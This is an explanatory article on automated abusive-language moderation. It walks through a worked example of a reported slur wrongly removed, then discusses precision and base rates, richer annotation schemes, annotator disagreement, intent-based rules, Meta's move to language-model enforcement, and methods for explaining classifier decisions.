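# Explanation, appeal and feedback in automated abusive-language moderation

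## How automated abuse decisions are made and why the yes-or-no label was questioned

Content moderation means deciding which posts an online platform shows, hides or deletes. Much of it concerns abusive language, which is text that a platform's rules or the law restrict, such as hate speech, harassment, threats and insults. Users of large platforms write far more than any staff could read, so the platforms run the text through classifiers, programs that sort items into categories. Developers train classifiers on examples that people have labelled.

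Most research on automated abusive-language moderation has used classifiers that give a binary label, abusive or not abusive. In *Confronting Abusive Language Online*, a survey of that research, Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser (2020) asked whether a platform also needs to give reasons for the decision, provide a way to appeal it, and use what the appeals reveal to improve the classifier.

### From post to action

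Suppose a user posts "A man on the bus called me a [slur] and nobody said a word", with the slur typed in full. Long before this post, the platform's developers collected thousands of older posts and had people (annotators) mark each one as abusive or not. Where annotators disagreed, the developers usually kept the majority's answer. They then adjusted the classifier until its output matched those answers as closely as they could.

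The trained classifier gives each new post a score between 0 and 1, which is higher the more the post looks like the abusive examples. Suppose the bus post gets 0.91. The platform acts on posts that score above its chosen threshold of 0.80, so it removes the post as hate speech without anyone having read it.

Removal is the harshest of the usual actions. The platform can also demote a post, which keeps it online but shows it to fewer people, or send it to a human moderator. It can combine these actions by using several cut-offs, so that it removes a post scoring 0.91 immediately but sends one scoring 0.70 to a moderator.

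Perspective API is a scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit that other websites can connect to their own systems. Kiritchenko and colleagues report that Jigsaw adjusts the scores so that each approximates the percentage of people who would find the comment toxic. A score of 0.91 therefore means that about nine in ten readers would object. This is easily mistaken for a measure of how severe the post is. For classifiers in general, the survey found it unclear how well scores follow people's sense of severity. The score also doesn't distinguish a person using a slur from a person reporting one. A classifier trained on examples where the slur appears mostly in attacks will also tend to give a high score to a post reporting it.

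Several people have a stake in the result. The poster loses a post and, after enough removals, may lose an account. The target of abuse suffers when the classifier misses it. The reporter flags a post to the platform and waits for an answer. The moderator reads whatever the system passes on, and Kiritchenko and colleagues cite high rates of burn-out, depression and post-traumatic stress in that job. The developer picks the training examples and tunes the system. The error in the bus post is particularly bad because the poster is also the target of the slur, so the rule against hate speech removed a post by someone it is meant to protect.

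### Why a good classifier still removes many harmless posts

If the platform bans attacks but lets people describe them, removing the bus post is a mistake. Such mistakes add up even when the classifier is good. Suppose users write one million posts and 1% of them are abusive. The classifier flags 90% of the abusive posts and 1% of the harmless ones, and the platform removes every flagged post.

| | Removed | Left up | Total |
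|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive posts | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmless posts | 9,900 | 980,100 | 990,000 |
| All posts | 18,900 | 981,100 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of abusive posts that the classifier catches, here 90%. Precision is the share of removals that were correct, here 9,000 out of 18,900, or about 48%. More than half of the removed posts broke no rule. Harmless posts far outnumber abusive ones, so wrongly removing 1% of the 990,000 harmless posts accounts for more removals (9,900) than catching 90% of the 10,000 abusive posts (9,000).

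If *p* is the abusive share of all posts, *r* is recall and *f* is the share of harmless posts that the classifier flags, then precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). On a test set in which half the posts are abusive, the same classifier's precision is about 99%. Research collections usually contain more abuse than real traffic does, so precision measured on them can be higher than it would be in use. Random samples contain very little abuse, so researchers search for posts with known abusive words to get enough examples, as Kiritchenko and colleagues describe.

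Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is even less informative here. The classifier above is 98.9% accurate, while a program that never removed anything would be 99% accurate. The survey notes that many studies report accuracy in the 80% range, and that one automated decision in five would then be wrong. That is a fair warning about the technology of the time, but the figure comes from test sets, and the error rate would differ on a platform with a different mix of posts.

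A platform can raise the threshold. Suppose a cut-off of 0.95 reduced the share of harmless posts flagged to 0.1% and recall to 70%. Precision would rise to about 88%, and the bus post would stay up. But the platform would leave 3,000 abusive posts online instead of 1,000, exposing their targets to more abuse.

Meta estimates the precision of its moderation, the share of content it acted on that really broke the rules, by having reviewers label a sample of that content (*Precision*, 2025). It first disclosed global figures in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Precision was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was wrongful. By the end of June 2026, the averages were around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

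That is far better than 48%, mostly because Meta wrongly removes less than 0.1% of everything people post, against about 1% in the invented example. But users post hundreds of billions of items a quarter, so even an error rate of one in 100,000 would mean more than a million wrongful removals in that time. The average also covers every sort of violation, including nudity and drug sales, and precision on hate speech could be well below it. Precision can also drop. Meta disclosed in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that a bug in late 2025 had more than doubled the number of false positives for "a very brief period".

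### The argument against stopping at the label

Kiritchenko and colleagues at the National Research Council Canada circulated their survey in 2020 and published it in 2021. They assessed the technical literature against eight principles that recur in ethical guidelines for AI, such as fairness, transparency and human control of technology. They criticized classifiers for making mistakes, but their main criticism was that the field had treated classification as the final step. Most studies did not say what a platform should do with a post after detecting it, or what should happen when the system is wrong.

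Abuse ranges from explicit threats to stereotypes that a writer may not notice using, and researchers define its categories so differently that their datasets are often incompatible. One team questioned 10–15% of the human labels in two widely used collections. A binary label hides this variation and disagreement, so a post on which annotators split three to two looks the same in training as one on which they all agreed. *Towards Ethics by Design in Online Abusive Content Detection* (Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi, 2020) proposed recording the severity and subject of each post instead.

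Moderation errors affect some groups more than others. The survey cites a 2019 finding that leading detectors were 1.5 times more likely to mark posts by Black writers as offensive, and reports from Black activists that Facebook deleted posts about their own experiences of racism. The bus post is a similar case. Because wrongful removals fall on the people who most often have a slur to report, a platform can't defend them as a burden that everyone shares, as it might if they were random.

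The poster also needs to know the reason for a decision to respond to it. In autumn 2020, Facebook's system removed apparently innocuous advertisements placed by small businesses. The owners lost revenue, and because they did not know what had triggered the removals, they could not avoid further ones. The writer of the bus post has the same problem. "Hate speech" is only the name of a rule, so the writer cannot tell from it that one quoted word may have led to the decision.

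Kiritchenko and colleagues object to yes-or-no actions as well as yes-or-no labels. Platforms tended either to delete a post permanently or to show it to everyone. The survey collects milder options, including quarantining a suspect message so that its recipients can decide whether to see it, and asking the writer to confirm before posting. These options still need a threshold to pick out suspect messages, but they make mistakes less harmful. The survey accepts that severe, explicit abuse has to be removed quickly.

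The survey recommends human review for the remaining mistakes and describes two ways to arrange it. In pre-moderation, the system sends posts that look problematic, or that it cannot classify with confidence, to a moderator before anyone else can see them. This keeps abusive posts from the public, but it also delays harmless posts and stalls conversations. In post-moderation, the system acts by itself, and a person reviews the case only if the user asks.

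Checking all 18,900 flagged posts in the million, at thirty seconds each, would take one moderator about 157 hours, or roughly four working weeks. Reviewing only the appeals takes less time, but it helps only posters who know that they can appeal and understand what they are appealing against. Sending only the uncertain cases to a person would miss the bus post, because its score of 0.91 was too high to count as uncertain. Kiritchenko and colleagues argue that for post-moderation to work, the platform has to present the outcome and the factors behind it in an understandable form. Ideally, they add, the moderator's answer then goes back into the classifier.

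They therefore closed by asking whether a label of abusive or not abusive is sufficient, how the platform can explain the decision, how the user can appeal it, and whether the classifier can learn from the result. They did not claim to have answers, and they were pessimistic about explanation. They wrote that the most accessible explanation gives the reasons in plain language, but that the language technology of the time could not do this reliably. Models could predict fairly well whether a post was offensive but struggled to state what it implied. In their view, the best a platform could realistically offer was a reliability score for the prediction.

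### Language models and the state of moderation in 2026

Large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce ordinary prose, have removed that limit. A model can compare the platform's rule with the bus post, decide whether the rule covers it, and write a paragraph of reasons. Readable reasons are no longer hard to get, but they may not reflect what actually produced the decision.

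The older sort of tool is meanwhile disappearing. Perspective API was the best-known scoring service of its kind, and the *New York Times* announced in 2018 that it was using Perspective in comment moderation. As of early December 2026 the service still runs, but it will close after the 31st. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* set February 2026 as the cut-off for new usage requests. Jigsaw says that AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool has fallen, and it offers no help with migration. Discourse, which makes software for online forums, had a plugin for Perspective. On its support forum, users are advised to switch to Discourse's general AI tools.

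The biggest change is at Meta, which announced on 19 March 2026 that over the next few years it would move content enforcement to more advanced AI systems and rely less on outside vendors (Meta, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that these systems are built on large language models and names Accenture among the contractors whose staff had reviewed posts by hand. Meta expects the systems to work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, where its earlier ones covered about 80 languages, and to understand slang and coded words better. It promises to switch only where a system has consistently beaten its current methods in tests.

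Meta has published strong early results on other problems. One system stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no review team had caught. Another found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the human teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. User reports about impersonation of the most-impersonated celebrities fell by more than 80%. None of these tasks requires judging whether someone is using a slur or quoting it, so the results are weak evidence for cases like the bus post.

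In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta commits to having its experts write the policies, train and evaluate the systems, and handle the most complex and high-impact decisions, such as final decisions on appeals over disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. Users can still appeal the removal of a single post, but Meta does not promise that a person will read the appeal. Meta also launched an AI support assistant, which among other things is meant to help users see why their content came down and what their appeal options are, so the writer of the bus post may now have one AI system explain a decision made by another.

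Accounts from inside Meta are much more negative. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), a summary by the news site bdnews24 of a *Guardian* investigation, reports that layoffs had cut some moderation groups by half or two-thirds and that automated tools struggle with nuance, especially outside English. In *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Harrison Dupré (2026) quotes an employee from the same investigation who said it had become "so much more difficult" to reach someone able to help with a nuanced case.

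Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be true, because overall accuracy can improve while decisions about quoted slurs, satire or posts in smaller languages get worse. Meta gave no breakdown that would show whether this had happened. Even if its figure is right, the new systems still make 87 mistakes for every 100 that human reviewers would have made.

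## What a yes-or-no label leaves out

To show how well its new systems handle quoted slurs, Meta would need to record which posts quote one, and a binary label can't record that. Suppose a second user answers a stranger with "Nobody wants you on our bus, [slur]". A classifier could easily give this reply the same 0.91 score as the bus post and label both abusive, although the two posts are otherwise very different.

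| | The bus post | The reply |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of abuse | Reports an insult | Insults someone |
| Target | The writer, insulted by a man offline | The user who receives it |
| Severity | Low, though the slur may upset readers | High |
| Wording | Explicit, slur typed in full | Explicit, slur typed in full |
| Writer's intent | To tell people what happened | To humiliate |
| Useful context | The writer's other posts | The post it answers |
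| Rule broken | None, if users may describe attacks | The ban on slurs against a person |
| Annotators who say "abusive" | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

A majority vote removes even the difference in the last row. The posts are alike only in their wording, which is what a text classifier learns most easily.

A yes-or-no label doesn't show how severe a comment is. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants rated 39% of comments slightly or moderately toxic and 8% very or extremely toxic. A label that put everything toxic into one class would mix the worst comments with almost five times as many milder ones.

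### Schemes that record more

In *Understanding Abuse*, Waseem, Davidson and colleagues (2017) noted that messages one team labelled hate speech counted as merely offensive under another team's guidelines. They argued that two distinctions, which a yes-or-no label doesn't record, account for most of these differences. The abuse may be directed at a particular person or entity, or at a whole group, such as everyone of one religion. It may also be explicit, as a slur is, or implicit, so that a reader needs outside knowledge to recognise it.

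Implicit abuse can look like praise, as in a comment admiring the "breathtaking" intelligence of a beauty pageant contestant who had just given a poor answer. Implicit abuse can also rely on code words, such as "skypes", used on some forums to mean Jews. A list of slurs will find much explicit abuse but miss nearly all abuse of this kind.

The bus post contains explicit abuse of one person, but the abuser is a man who may not use the platform. The two questions classify abuse that an annotator has already recognised, and neither covers who is speaking. Waseem and colleagues do note that victims of abuse also use abusive terms, so a keyword alone shouldn't decide whether a post is abusive.

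*Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Offensive Language Identification Dataset (OLID), which contains 14,100 tweets. Annotators decided whether each tweet was offensive, then whether it insulted or threatened anyone, and then whether the target was an individual, a group or something else, such as an organisation. Of the 4,640 offensive tweets, 551 had no target and were just swearing. A platform that used only the first label, offensive or not, would treat them like insults.

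An OLID annotator would probably label the bus post offensive, because any unacceptable language counts, but would then have trouble deciding whether it is targeted. The post contains an insult and a victim, but its writer insults nobody, so "untargeted" is the closest label. With that label, the post would stay up on a platform that removes only targeted insults.

*Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) tried to record what posts imply. Crowd workers judged whether each of 44,671 posts could offend anyone, whether its author probably meant to offend, and whether the post was sexual. If the post concerned a group, they named the group, described in their own words what the post implied about it, and guessed whether the author belonged to it. For example, the implied statement in a remark about not lowering standards to hire more women is that women are less qualified.

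The guess about the author's own group matters most for the bus post, because readers take a slur differently when it comes from someone it describes. It was also the least reliable. Workers agreed on it 94% of the time, but mostly because the answer was nearly always no. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.17, compared with 0.51 for offensiveness.

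The language models of the time learned the easy fields, such as offensiveness, where the best reached an F1 score of about 79% (F1 combines precision and recall into one number and is high only if both are). But most models never predicted that an author belonged to the group. When asked for the implied statement, they tended to produce a stock stereotype unrelated to the post. Kiritchenko and colleagues had this weakness in mind when they doubted that systems could explain themselves. Newer models write far better implications, but annotators who can't tell who is speaking still can't supply reliable labels for testing them.

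Kirk, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *SemEval-2023 Task 10*, ran a competition to classify sexist comments at three levels of detail. They collected 20,000 comments from Reddit and from Gab, a social network with a large far-right following, and trained 19 women to label them. The first level is whether a comment is sexist. The second sorts sexist comments into four categories: threats, derogation, animosity (subtler sexism, such as backhanded compliments) and prejudiced discussion, which denies or excuses discrimination. The third splits these categories into 11 classes.

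The best systems reached macro-F1 scores of 0.87, 0.73 and 0.56 on the three levels. Macro-F1 averages F1 over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The scores of OLID's best baselines also fell, from 0.80 to 0.69 to 0.47. Two of the 11 classes contain the same gendered slurs, and differ in whether the writer is attacking women or using the slurs casually. The systems often confused these two classes, a mistake similar to the one that led to the bus post's removal. Kirk and colleagues also found several comments that spoke out against sexism but that all ten leading systems marked as sexist.

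Eight years after Waseem and colleagues set out their two questions, *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025) still found no widely accepted scheme for classifying abusive language, so models trained on different datasets give inconsistent answers. This mainly hurts researchers who want to combine data or compare results, since a platform could choose a scheme that matches its own rules.

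### How much people disagree

Finer categories still depend on the annotators having judged the post correctly. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) measured how well a toxicity classifier scores when every annotator's opinion counts, not just the majority's. It used 1.8 million comments collected by Jigsaw, each rated by at least four people.

Annotators may disagree because they hold different opinions or because some of them slip. Slips can be estimated from about 100,000 cases in which the same person rated the same comment twice. If people depart from their own usual answer with probability *e*, two ratings by one person will differ with probability *d* = 2*e*(1 − *e*). Among comments that 55% to 60% of annotators called toxic, *d* was 0.29, so *e* is about 0.18. If *s* is the observed share of "toxic" ratings, the share of people who really hold that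 view is roughly (*s* − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*), or zero if *e* is larger than *s*. A 60–40 split becomes about 65–35, so calling that comment toxic is right for about 65% of people and wrong for about 35%.

Gordon and colleagues applied this to a model built on a popular design from Jigsaw's public competition. Its ROC AUC, the chance that it scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, fell from 0.973 to 0.726, where random guessing would give 0.5. Recall fell from 0.827 to 0.499, while precision barely changed.

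A better model would not have helped much. A hypothetical classifier that always matched the majority had an AUC of 0.734 and a recall of 0.494, so about half of the individual judgements that a comment was toxic were about comments the majority considered fine. After the same correction, an image classifier that always matched the majority had 91% accuracy. A second method of estimating annotators' slips put the toxicity classifier's AUC at 0.806, but both figures are far below what the usual tests report.

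This measures whether people would agree with a decision, not whether a moderator applied a written rule correctly. A platform can reasonably enforce a rule that a third of its users dislike. Moderators who share a set of rules would probably disagree with one another less than strangers would.

In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) checked how often Reddit moderators overrule each other. Volunteers moderate Reddit's topic forums, called subreddits, approving and removing comments with the help of bots. The researchers used five years of public logs, up to November 2022, from 24 subreddits that had chosen to publish them. They counted a case as disputed if two moderators, human or bot, had taken opposite actions on the same comment. Disputed cases made up 13.5% of the 4.3 million actions.

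That figure counts actions, and every disputed comment has at least two, so at most about 8% of the 3.7 million comments were disputed. Most of the subreddits were political or controversial, so quieter forums may see fewer disputes.

Most of the disputes are humans correcting bots, not deep disagreements. In 87% of the disputed sequences, a bot acted first and a human last, and in nearly all of those the human restored what the bot had removed. The abstract gives bots' share of disputed cases as only "almost half", but that is probably a count of actions, since a bot's removal and a person's reversal contribute one each. In one case, a keyword filter removed a comment containing "entrenched" because it matched "tren", a string on the list for a banned transgender topic, and the removal was later reversed.

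Only about 8% of the sequences both began and ended with a human. When two people disagreed, the one who reversed the decision had on average been a moderator for 51 days longer. Across all disputes, trolling accounted for almost 10% of the cases with a recorded reason, compared with 5% of undisputed cases. Disputes were also relatively common over "brigading", in which users of one subreddit go to another to disrupt it. Whether something is trolling or brigading depends on the user's intent. Formatting rules caused few disputes.

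The logs also often don't show which rule a moderator applied. Only 594,000 of the 3.7 million comments, about 16%, came with a reason that the researchers could interpret. For the rest, the log records little more than a removal or an approval, so the moderator's decision is in effect a yes-or-no label.

Alipour and colleagues gave six language models, including GPT-5 Mini, a subreddit's rules and a comment, and compared the answers with the moderators' final decision. The best model, Llama 70B, scored a macro-F1 of 0.61 on cases that humans had settled without dispute and 0.51 on disputes between humans. Guessing would score about 0.5. They conclude that better models may not be enough, but their evidence is thin because they tested models well short of today's strongest and left out the conversation around the comment. The scores may be low mostly because the text contained little of the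 information needed to decide.

### Rules that depend on intent

Under many platform rules, whether a post is allowed depends partly on the writer's purpose. In its rules as of May 2024, Instagram said it might allow hate speech that users shared to challenge such speech or raise awareness of it, and asked them to express that intent clearly. There would be a good case for allowing the bus post under such a rule, if whoever applied the rule could tell what the post was for.

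In *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content on social media*, Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2025) examined whether detection research could support rules of this kind. They reviewed 42 datasets of abusive language. The annotation guidelines for 20 mentioned intent, and the creators of 15 gave annotators some context, such as the surrounding conversation or details about the user. Only three datasets included both, along with a question about the target. Of 168 papers on detection algorithms, 16 used information about the user and two took a platform's rules into account.

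So most of these models learned from labels given by people who didn't have the facts the rules call for, which can lead to silly mistakes. For example, Wang and colleagues report that ToxicBERT, a widely used classifier, flagged a joking threat to kill someone over dirty dishes as a real one.

Adding context can reduce agreement, because annotators who know more about a post may interpret it in more ways. But missing context also causes disagreement. When Kirk and colleagues reviewed 24 comments that their annotators had mislabelled, they judged that nine could have been labelled either way, depending on context or a slightly different reading of the guidelines.

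A post can also involve more than one person's intent. *The Unappreciated Role of Intent in Algorithmic Moderation of Social Media Content* (2024), an earlier version of the study, distinguishes the person who creates content from those who post or share it. The man on the bus used the slur to insult, and the writer repeated it to report him. A classifier that receives the text as one string has to work out that the man, not the writer, used the slur as an insult.

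The team also observes that requiring proof of intent narrows what a platform may remove. This is a drawback for the targets of abuse, who can suffer from a remark that its author considered a joke. Kirk and colleagues deliberately left the speaker's motives out of their categories because motives are hard to judge without broader context. TikTok's policy covered both intent and effect by banning content that "intends to or does attack" people.

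For reported slurs, a platform can avoid most of the difficulty by checking whether the text applies the slur to someone or reports that someone else did, instead of trying to judge the writer's state of mind. In the bus post, the words "called me" show that the writer is reporting the slur. This check wouldn't help with irony, or with a slur that members of a group use among themselves.

### Responses between removing a post and leaving it alone

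Kiritchenko and colleagues' milder options, such as quarantine and a request to confirm before posting, become more useful when the platform knows something about the kind of abuse. Quarantine suits the reply because its recipient can choose whether to open it, but the bus post has no recipient. Demotion suits mild or doubtful posts, but users may never learn of it, so a wrongful demotion can go uncorrected for longer than a wrongful removal.

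When the intent behind a post is unclear, the best response is a prompt before posting. Wang and colleagues suggest asking users what they mean to do with a post, which gives them a moment to reconsider and provides evidence that a moderator can use later. They cite earlier research in which prompts, warnings and similar obstacles reduced offensive language and the sharing of misinformation. They also admit that platforms make their money from quick, easy posting and have little reason to slow it down.

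A hypothetical example shows when a milder response is better than removing a post or doing nothing. Let *q* be the probability that a post is an attack. Suppose that removing a harmless post and leaving up an attack each carry a loss of 10. Prompting the writer carries a loss of 1 if the post is harmless, because it annoys the writer, and 3 if it is an attack, because some attackers will lie and post anyway. The expected loss is 10(1 − *q*) for removal, 10*q* for doing nothing and 1 + 2*q* for the prompt. The prompt has the lowest expected loss when *q* is between 0.125 and 0.75.

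The platform would still remove the bus post at a score of 0.91. But that score measures how closely the post resembles abusive examples, and the calculation requires the probability that this writer is attacking someone. Estimating that probability more accurately requires the information about target and speaker that the binary label leaves out.

### Objections to finer labels

A post either stays up or comes down, so one could argue that the platform needs only a yes-or-no label. Gordon and colleagues make a version of this point, noting that even if a model perfectly predicted how opinions divide, the platform would still have to make a single decision that some people would reject. For an explicit threat of violence, a yes-or-no label may be all that anyone wants.

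A single decision can depend on several facts. The rule "Remove if the post contains a slur, the writer applies it to someone, and no exception covers it" has three conditions but gives one yes or no. If the system stores only that answer, nobody can later tell which condition it got wrong. Developers then don't know which part to fix, and the platform can't count mistakes on quoted slurs separately.

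Disagreement among annotators is a harder objection to answer. Even when participants in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* all agreed that a comment was toxic, they disagreed about whether it was, say, a threat or an insult. The first two OLID annotators gave the same answers at every level for only about 60% of tweets. A platform that told users which of 11 kinds of sexism they had committed would often be wrong, and would look more certain than it was.

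Finer labels are only part of the cause of these problems. Two-thirds of the OLID tweets were ultimately labelled not offensive and had no finer labels to disagree about, so at least some of the 40% disagreement was over the yes-or-no question. Small classes also hurt the classifiers. Kirk and colleagues' class for condescending explanations had 47 training examples out of 14,000 comments, and they say they can't separate the effect of classes being rare from the effect of their being similar. A system with levels can fall back on a broader category when its confidence in the narrow one is low.

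Still, the drop in agreement is a good reason to add only the few distinctions that the platform's rules need. For the bus post, one extra field that separates using a slur from reporting one would be more useful than a long list of categories. The platform can also keep the annotators' split at no extra cost, since it has already paid for the individual ratings, and a post that divides annotators three to two is an obvious candidate for human review.

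The last objection is that even a finer label doesn't fully explain a decision. Kirk and colleagues argue that their categories make decisions explainable because they show why a comment counts as sexist, but that is generous. If the platform told the writer of the bus post that the system had found a "targeted insult", the writer still wouldn't know which words had led to that result or whether the system had taken the quotation into account. Even so, that label would be more useful than "hate speech", because the writer could reply that the post insults nobody and that the only person it describes as a target is its author.

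## Methods for explaining an abuse decision

According to *Tackling Online Abuse* (Mishra, Yannakoudakis and Shutova, 2019), an explainable system should give evidence of the writer's intent, so that people can tell abuse from sarcasm or humour. It should also highlight the abusive language, whether explicit or implied, and identify the target. *Modeling Users and Online Communities for Abuse Detection* (2021), by the same researchers, adds that the system should identify the stereotype behind the abuse.

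These items depend on one another. Mishra and colleagues give the example "You're a pig!", which may be a slur if the target belongs to certain religions and is otherwise a remark about cleanliness. For the bus post, an explanation that covered the intent, the slur and its target would show that the removal was a mistake, while one that pointed only to the slur would seem to justify the removal.

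An explanation can be convincing but false. Suppose a classifier removes every post that contains a particular slur, and the platform tells the author of "Nobody wants you on our bus, [slur]" that the post was removed because it insulted another user. That explanation is plausible, meaning that it agrees with the reasons people would give. But it isn't faithful, because it doesn't reflect what produced the decision. The classifier would have removed the post whoever the slur was aimed at.

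### Removing words and rescoring the post

The simplest way to explain a classifier's score is occlusion, which deletes each word in turn, scores the post again and records the change. The words whose deletion lowers the score most are highlighted. Here are some invented scores for the bus post.

| Version of the post | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Full post | 0.91 | |
| Without the slur | 0.22 | −0.69 |
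| Without "called me" | 0.92 | +0.01 |
| Without "bus" | 0.91 | 0 |
| The slur alone | 0.88 | −0.03 |

Occlusion would highlight the slur as the rationale, the words that the explanation marks as the reason for the label. Two measures test whether a rationale is faithful. Comprehensiveness is the full post's score minus its score without the rationale, and a high value means that the classifier relied on those words. Sufficiency is the full post's score minus the score of the rationale alone, and a value near zero means that those words were enough to produce nearly the same score. For the slur, comprehensiveness is 0.91 − 0.22 = 0.69 and sufficiency is 0.91 − 0.88 = 0.03.

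The highlight faithfully shows that the score came mainly from the slur, which exposes the classifier's error. The other thirteen words together raised the score by only 0.03. The words "called me" show that the poster is reporting the slur, but they lowered the score by only 0.01. A classifier that recognised the report would have scored the full post far below the slur alone. But a moderator who saw only the highlighted slur could easily conclude that the classifier was right, so the platform should show the scores too.

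Occlusion can fail when either of two words is enough to produce the score. If a post contains two slurs, deleting either one may leave the score at 0.90, so both will look unimportant. Highlighting only one of them would also give a comprehensiveness and a sufficiency near zero, so the highlight would pass the sufficiency test but fail the comprehensiveness test. Researchers therefore report both measures.

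LIME, a popular alternative, handles posts with two slurs better. It makes many copies of the post with random sets of words missing, scores each copy, and fits a simple weighted sum that approximates the scores. Each word's weight in the sum is its importance. The score falls sharply only in copies that lack both slurs, so both get some of the weight. SHAP, a related method, averages each word's effect over many combinations of the other words. Both methods need only the classifier's scores, so they work with any classifier.

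Deleting words produces text nobody writes, such as "A man on the bus called me a and nobody said a word." Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* that a classifier has rarely seen such text in training. Some of the change in its score may therefore come from the broken sentence rather than the missing word. The two faithfulness measures also delete words, so they have the same problem, and the 0.69 above is only approximate.

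### Necessary words and sufficient words

Balkır, Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser argue that a word can be important to a classifier's verdict in two ways. It is necessary if changing it would change the verdict, and sufficient if the verdict would stay the same whatever the other words were. In "I hate women", a good hate speech classifier should treat "women" as necessary, since "I hate oranges" isn't hate speech. It shouldn't treat "women" as sufficient, or it would flag every post that contains the word.

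To estimate a word's necessity, the method blanks out the word, usually along with some others, and has a language model fill the gaps with ordinary text. Necessity is the share of these rewrites in which the verdict flips, with more weight given to rewrites that change fewer words. To estimate sufficiency, the method keeps the word, rewrites other parts of the post and counts how often the verdict stays hateful. The method generates about 100 rewrites for each word.

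Balkır and colleagues trained the gap-filling model only on harmless posts, because a model also trained on hateful ones might complete a sentence about women with an insult. The classifier would then correctly flag the completed sentence, and the word "women" would wrongly appear sufficient to trigger the flag.

(This sufficiency is a probability, and a high value means that the word triggers the verdict almost anywhere. The sufficiency of a highlight is a difference between scores, and there a value near zero is the sign that the words were enough.)

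The team tested six classifiers built on BERT, a language model from Google. For each of three collections of posts, they trained one classifier on hate speech labels and another on broader abuse labels. They then measured how each classifier treated the words "women" and "Muslims" in openly hateful sentences, and compared the results with its mistakes on harmless sentences about the same groups. All the sentences came from HateCheck, a set of tests built from templates. Here are the results for "Muslims" from three of the classifiers, two trained on the collection of Davidson and colleagues and one on that of Founta and colleagues.

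| Classifier | SHAP | LIME | Necessity | Sufficiency | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, abuse labels | 0.39 | 0.042 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse labels | 0.37 | −0.032 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 22% |
| Davidson, hate labels | 0.89 | −0.002 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 78% |

SHAP gives the first two classifiers nearly the same score, although one flagged more than three times as many harmless sentences as the other. LIME gives "Muslims" an importance of about zero for a classifier that flagged 78% of the harmless sentences about Muslims. Sufficiency matches the classifiers' mistakes much more closely, including the difference between the two groups. For the classifier trained on Founta's hate labels, sufficiency was 0.29 for "women" and 0.81 for "Muslims", and the classifier flagged 2% of the harmless sentences about women and 78% of those about Muslims.

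Low necessity predicted a different mistake, flagging complaints about objects as abuse. The classifier trained on Founta's abuse labels had the lowest necessity for both groups, and it flagged 37% of these test cases, which include "I really can't stand cauliflower."

The evidence covers two groups and short English template sentences, and the rewrites were less fluent when the model had more gaps to fill. The method would still be valuable for the bus post. If the developers kept the slur, replaced the rest with harmless text in 100 different ways, and the classifier still flagged 95 of the results, it would probably also remove court reports that quote the slur and questions about what it means. The score of one post could not show this. The method takes many classifier runs per word, so it suits an audit by the developers better than a notice to every user.

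### Models that learn people's reasons

Developers can also train a classifier on the reasons people give for their labels. For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, and three crowd workers labelled each one hateful, offensive or normal. If most of them chose hateful or offensive, annotators then marked the words that justified the label. They marked an average of about 5.5 words per post, and the average post had 23 words.

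Neural networks such as BERT give each word a weight, called attention, when they combine the words into a summary of the post. Mathew and colleagues averaged the annotators' marks into a target for these weights. Training penalized the network both for wrong labels and for attention that differed from the target. The trained model labels a post, and the five words with the most attention serve as its highlight. In the Toxic Spans competition at the SemEval workshop in 2021, systems predicted the highlight directly by marking the parts of a comment that made it toxic.

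Mathew and colleagues tested the models for accuracy, plausibility and faithfulness. The plausibility figure here is token F1, which measures how well the words a model highlights match the ones people marked.

| Model and source of highlight | Accuracy | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, labels only; attention | 0.690 | 0.497 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT, labels and reasons; attention | 0.698 | 0.411 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
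| BERT, labels and reasons; LIME | 0.698 | 0.452 | 0.500 | 0.004 |
| Older recurrent network, labels and reasons; attention | 0.629 | 0.506 | 0.281 | 0.039 |

BERT trained on people's reasons got the most labels right, but its explanations were not the best. Its attention matched the annotators' marks less well than ordinary BERT's did, and its sufficiency was the worst of all the models tested. The recurrent network's highlights were the most like people's, but it was right only 63% of the time. Mathew and colleagues conclude that a slightly less accurate model with much better explanations may be preferable for some tasks.

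The two middle rows come from the same classifier, so they compare two ways of explaining the same decisions. LIME's highlights were clearly more faithful than attention's, even though the team had trained the attention to point to the right words.

Later work weakens the idea that accuracy and good explanations conflict. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) reran several methods on the same posts. A newer way of training attention on the words people marked reached an accuracy of 0.696, almost the same as BERT's 0.698 above, with a token F1 of 0.651 and a sufficiency of −0.013. But no model was best on every measure, and they warn that attention may not faithfully reflect how a model reaches its decision.

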